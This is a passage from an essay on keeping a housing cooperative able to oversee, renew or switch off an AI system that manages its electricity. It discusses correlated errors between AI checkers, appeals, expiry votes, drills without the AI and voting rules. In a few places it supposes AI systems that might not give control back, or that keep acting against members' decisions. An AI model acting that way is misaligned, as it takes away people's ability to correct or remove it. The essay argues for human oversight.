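Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false accusations against households, and an accusation gets through only if both accept it. If the second checker is an exact copy of the first with the same data, it makes the same mistakes (a correlation of 1), so 10% still get through. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, which would let through 4.2% and 3.3%. A neighbour whose errors were unrelated to the software's would let through only 1%. In this example, halving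 the error rate helps more than using different families, because two models of the same family that each accepted 5% of false accusations would let through about 2%.

Mixing model families also had little measured benefit. In tests of 15 models, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. Under another way of reading the models' judgments, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. A second AI system is therefore worth having if it is accurate, but it can't replace the neighbours.

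The members can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. They could ask both systems whether flat 12 exceeded its share on a certain evening and, separately, whether it stayed within its share. If a system answers yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. The test misses a system that gets both answers wrong, because those answers are consistent with each other.

### Independent information and appeals

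In the experiments on human review, people caught more errors when they could consult the original documents. For the cooperative, the equivalent of those documents is a meter log the supplier can't edit, plus a few readings members take themselves each month. Asking another AI model to grade the regulator is a poor substitute. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others' answers, it gave weaker models credit for wrong answers that matched its own, and marked down models more accurate than itself.

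Information does little for a household that can't get a decision changed. During Robodebt, the tribunal could cancel individual debts but not the method that produced them. The cooperative could give its appeal panel more power by delaying each penalty until the panel has ruled, having the panel publish its reasons, and suspending a rule until the next meeting after three successful appeals against it. Some households would appeal just to postpone paying, but the panel could reduce this by hearing cases within two weeks. Törnberg warns that appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are independent, so the panel shouldn't rely on a summary from the system that flagged the household.

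### Expiry dates

An expiry date changes who needs a majority. Suppose any decision about the AI system's mandate needs votes from 21 of the 40 households, and 15 want to keep the system, 17 want to remove it and 8 don't vote. If the mandate is permanent, the system stays, because its opponents are four votes short of removing it. If the mandate expires each year, its supporters have to win a vote to renew it, and they are six short, so the system is removed.

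In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of whether to use an AI system at all as the first decision a group should make together. A renewal vote lets people make this decision again when they know more. Bachmann and colleagues also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get. In the cooperative, that might mean deciding whether subtenants, who pay the bills but own nothing, may vote on renewal.

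Legislatures often renew expiring laws with little change. The US Congress did this several times with the surveillance provision that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, which gave Congress a reason to change the law when the provision next expired. In 2015, Congress let the provision lapse briefly and then ended bulk collection.

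Members can also hardly vote freely on renewing the AI regulator if the heating might fail the day after they vote "no". They need a fallback that they know works.

### Overlapping authorities and the right to leave

Ostrom found that many long-lasting irrigation systems and fisheries had several centres of authority, with small groups making their own rules inside larger ones. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes a similar structure in which people, states, companies and AI systems check each other, and *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to firms that use AI agents. In the cooperative, the residents of each of the four staircases could set their own evening limits within a total for the building, while a federation of cooperatives audited the supplier. If one staircase tried a free allowance, residents of the others would see an option that the AI system had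 left off its shortlist. Residents of different staircases would also argue about who got to use the battery.

These authorities are less independent than they look if they all use similar AI systems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Part of the gap is harmless, since accurate employers would also agree about weak applicants. But a household that moved because an AI system kept flagging it might be flagged again in the next building if that building used a similar system.

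Moving house is a lot to ask of someone who objects to a tariff, so the cooperative could let households leave the AI system's tariff and stay in the building. They would pay a fixed rate and receive an equal share of the solar power. The meeting would have to set that rate, since an AI system that set it could make leaving too expensive. If thirty households switched, the members would know something was wrong even if nobody had written a complaint. But the people most able to improve the tariff might be the first to leave it.

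### Tracking who decides

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the human make-up of their decisive coalitions over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. Online groups called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) show that this is feasible. Their voting rules run as software, and members vote with tokens they can buy and sell. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) cites research which found that the three or four largest holders in each of four major DAOs could together settle almost every vote. In more than 14% of motions, the balance of tokens had shifted shortly before the decision, a change that an annual count would miss.

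In the cooperative, where the AI system has no vote, the members could instead record who wrote the winning text of each rule, whether anyone amended it, and whether a household proposed any option on the ballot. If members wrote or amended eight of the first ten rules but only one of the last ten, they should discuss why at a meeting, even if everybody likes the rules.

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control. The AI systems in charge might not return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing systems from every process might cost too much. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. They say this would take expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation, but an organisation can't be sure it has these until it tries.

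### A month without the AI system

The cooperative could switch its AI system off every November and run the building without it for the month. The fallback rule has to be simple enough for volunteers to apply. Suppose evening demand has to stay below 90 kilowatts. The members could reserve 10 kilowatts for medical equipment and other special needs, and limit each of the forty flats to 2 kilowatts (80 ÷ 40) between 5 and 9 p.m. Electricity would have one price all day, and a timer would charge the battery at midday and discharge it in the evening.

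The work would take about 31 hours:

- An operator reads the main meter and the weather forecast and adjusts the timer, for half an hour a day (15 hours).
- A bookkeeper calculates forty bills in a spreadsheet, at six minutes each (4 hours).
- Three members meet for an hour a week to decide on exceptions (12 hours between them).

Each person has a deputy who does the job for at least one of the four weeks. They need a guide to the manual controls, a year of meter readings that an ordinary spreadsheet can open, the tariff in plain language with a sample bill, and a list of past exceptions with the reasons for them. The members should keep these where the supplier can't block access to them.

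Governing the building involves more than running the battery, so during the month the members would also draft and vote on one change to the tariff, hear one appeal, and look for an error that an outsider had planted in the bills.

Circuit breakers and frost protection would stay on, and the drill would end early if any flat fell below 16°C. An electrician would block the supplier's remote access to the battery, because the system might otherwise keep correcting the members' mistakes without their knowledge. A disconnected copy of the system could go on making recommendations, which nobody would open until December. The members could then compare those recommendations with what they had done and estimate how much money the system saves.

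They could start with drills over a weekend in May and a week in September, but drills held only in May would mostly test how they manage on sunny evenings. They should also agree in advance what counts as success. For example, demand might have to stay below 90 kilowatts on 28 of the 30 evenings, with correct bills within a week and no calls to the supplier. If they failed, they would repeat the part that went wrong and renew the AI system's mandate for only six months at a time until they passed.

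Hospitals already rehearse working without their computers. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, some hospitals went back to paper records. The outage shows why organisations keep a fallback, but nobody seems to have tested whether a yearly drill is enough to preserve people's skill at writing rules.

### Rules that govern their own change

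*The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (Suber, 1990) explains why the members can't make these safeguards impossible to change. Suppose Article 20 of the statutes lets two-thirds of the members amend any article, and two-thirds vote to change Article 20 itself so that amendments need a unanimous vote. The new article is valid only under the two-thirds rule, which it contradicts. The Danish jurist Alf Ross concluded that a rule can't authorise its own replacement in this way.

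Suber accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but points out that it is common. He found it in 47 of the 50 American states, where lawyers hardly considered it controversial. In his view, such a rule is law because people and officials accept it as law, whether or not it follows logically from an older rule. For the same reason, a clause that declares itself unchangeable lasts only until a later generation decides to change it.

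This limits both what the members can protect and what they can lose. If they made the AI system's mandate irrevocable, the clause would bind them only while they and the courts accepted it. However, Suber's account assumes that people apply the law. A battery controller that carries out its rules as code will keep doing so whether or not anyone accepts them. The members therefore need a manual switch as well as a right to dismiss the AI system.

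The amendment rule, Article 20, also needs at least as much protection as the articles it governs. If removing the right to appeal takes two-thirds of the members but changing Article 20 takes only a simple majority, 21 households can amend Article 20 and then abolish appeals. *Self-governing systems* lists unrestricted self-modification among the problems such groups face and calls for enforceable limits on leaders who won't give up power.

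### Can a voting rule survive its own votes?

Gafni studied which voting rules would last if members could use them to adopt a different rule. In his basic model, each member prefers whichever rule makes the group's decisions match their own opinion more often. Opinions are independent, and each member is equally likely to be for or against any motion. A rule is self-maintaining if no proposal to replace it can pass under it.

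The cooperative's five-member board shows how majority rule can fail this test:

1. Under majority rule, a member gets their way if at least two of the other four agree, which happens 69% of the time (11 cases in 16). Three members propose that only they should vote. They would then each get their way 75% of the time, so they all support the proposal and it passes.
2. Two of the three, Ana and Ben, propose that a motion should pass whenever either of them supports it. They would each still get their way 75% of the time, so they are indifferent. If they vote for the change anyway, it passes by two votes to one.
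3. Ana proposes that she alone should decide. She would get her way every time, and under the current rule her support is enough.

Ana will never agree to another change, because no rule could suit her better. Gafni proves that, under these assumptions, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining, apart from technical exceptions such as a rule that rejects every motion. Any other rule can lead to a dictatorship through a series of valid votes.

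The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If indifferent members vote against change, step 2 fails and three people can go on sharing power. Gafni assumes that members don't look ahead, but a real person in Ben's position might foresee step 3. If indifferent members oppose change and every permitted rule must give all members equal votes, simple majority is the only rule that lasts.

The model covers only formal votes, not an AI system that controls the agenda without voting. But Gafni suggests that AI could reduce the number of people who share power. In an extension of the model, members also care about making correct decisions. If one person is right 60% of the time, a large committee of such people can be right almost always, a gain of nearly 40 percentage points. If AI advice makes one person right 95% of the time, a committee can add at most five points, so the people in charge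 have less reason to include others. The committee would add even less if all its members took advice from the same AI system.

### When to adopt safeguards

In Gafni's extended model, a group can end up with either a large committee or a few rulers, depending on where it starts. Harré similarly suggests that early decisions about how organisations use AI may have lasting effects. The cooperative should therefore adopt its safeguards before it installs the AI system, while members still know how to write a tariff and nobody's position depends on the new arrangement. These safeguards should include equal votes for every household, a protected amendment rule, an expiry date and a first successful drill.

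Gafni also warns that ordinary votes can change a constitution in practice and leave the written one without effect. For example, the board could sign a fifteen-year contract with the supplier, with a large penalty for leaving early. The members would still vote on the AI system's mandate every year, but they could hardly afford to reject it. The statutes could treat any contract that outlasts the mandate as an amendment.

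Some protection can come from outside the group. In many countries, the law generally requires cooperatives to give each member one vote, so a majority can't simply take away the others' votes. A cooperative that has already delegated too much could start by taking back one task when the contract for that task comes up for renewal.

### Does reversibility cost too much?

One could object that a group gives up the benefits of AI if it keeps checking the system, voting on it and switching it off. If the AI system saves each flat €12 a month compared with the fallback rule, a month's drill costs the building €480, or one-twelfth of the annual saving. Valuing the 31 hours of work at €20 an hour brings the total to €1,100.

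The drill may not be worth its cost. If there were a 5% chance each year that the members had to replace the system at short notice, the drill would have to reduce the resulting loss by €22,000, or €550 per flat, to pay for itself, which is a lot for a few weeks of muddled bills. On these figures, a full month every third year and a weekend in the other years might be enough. But a supplier also has to be more careful with customers who can leave. If the drill deterred it from raising its fee by €3 per flat per month, the members would save €1,440 a year.

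The objection also assumes that a better AI system always leaves people better off, but it may not in a model built by researchers at MIT. In the model, people who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning, which erodes the general knowledge that everyone relies on. Moderately accurate AI can bring a net benefit, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there can be a tipping point in how much shared knowledge survives. The model shows only that this is possible. If it is right, a drill that trains several deputies is worth more than one that keeps a single expert in practice.

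The objection is strongest where a pause would be dangerous or ruin the group. A trading firm might lose its customers in a month without AI, and nobody could balance a national electricity grid by hand for that long. Such organisations could practise on one part of their work at a time. They could also rehearse switching to a different AI system, since people can replace a regulator without being able to do its job themselves. The new system might share some of the old one's errors, but the old supplier could no longer count on being irreplaceable. If no safe rehearsal is possible, the group should treat the delegation as permanent and require the same majority for it as for a change to its constitution.
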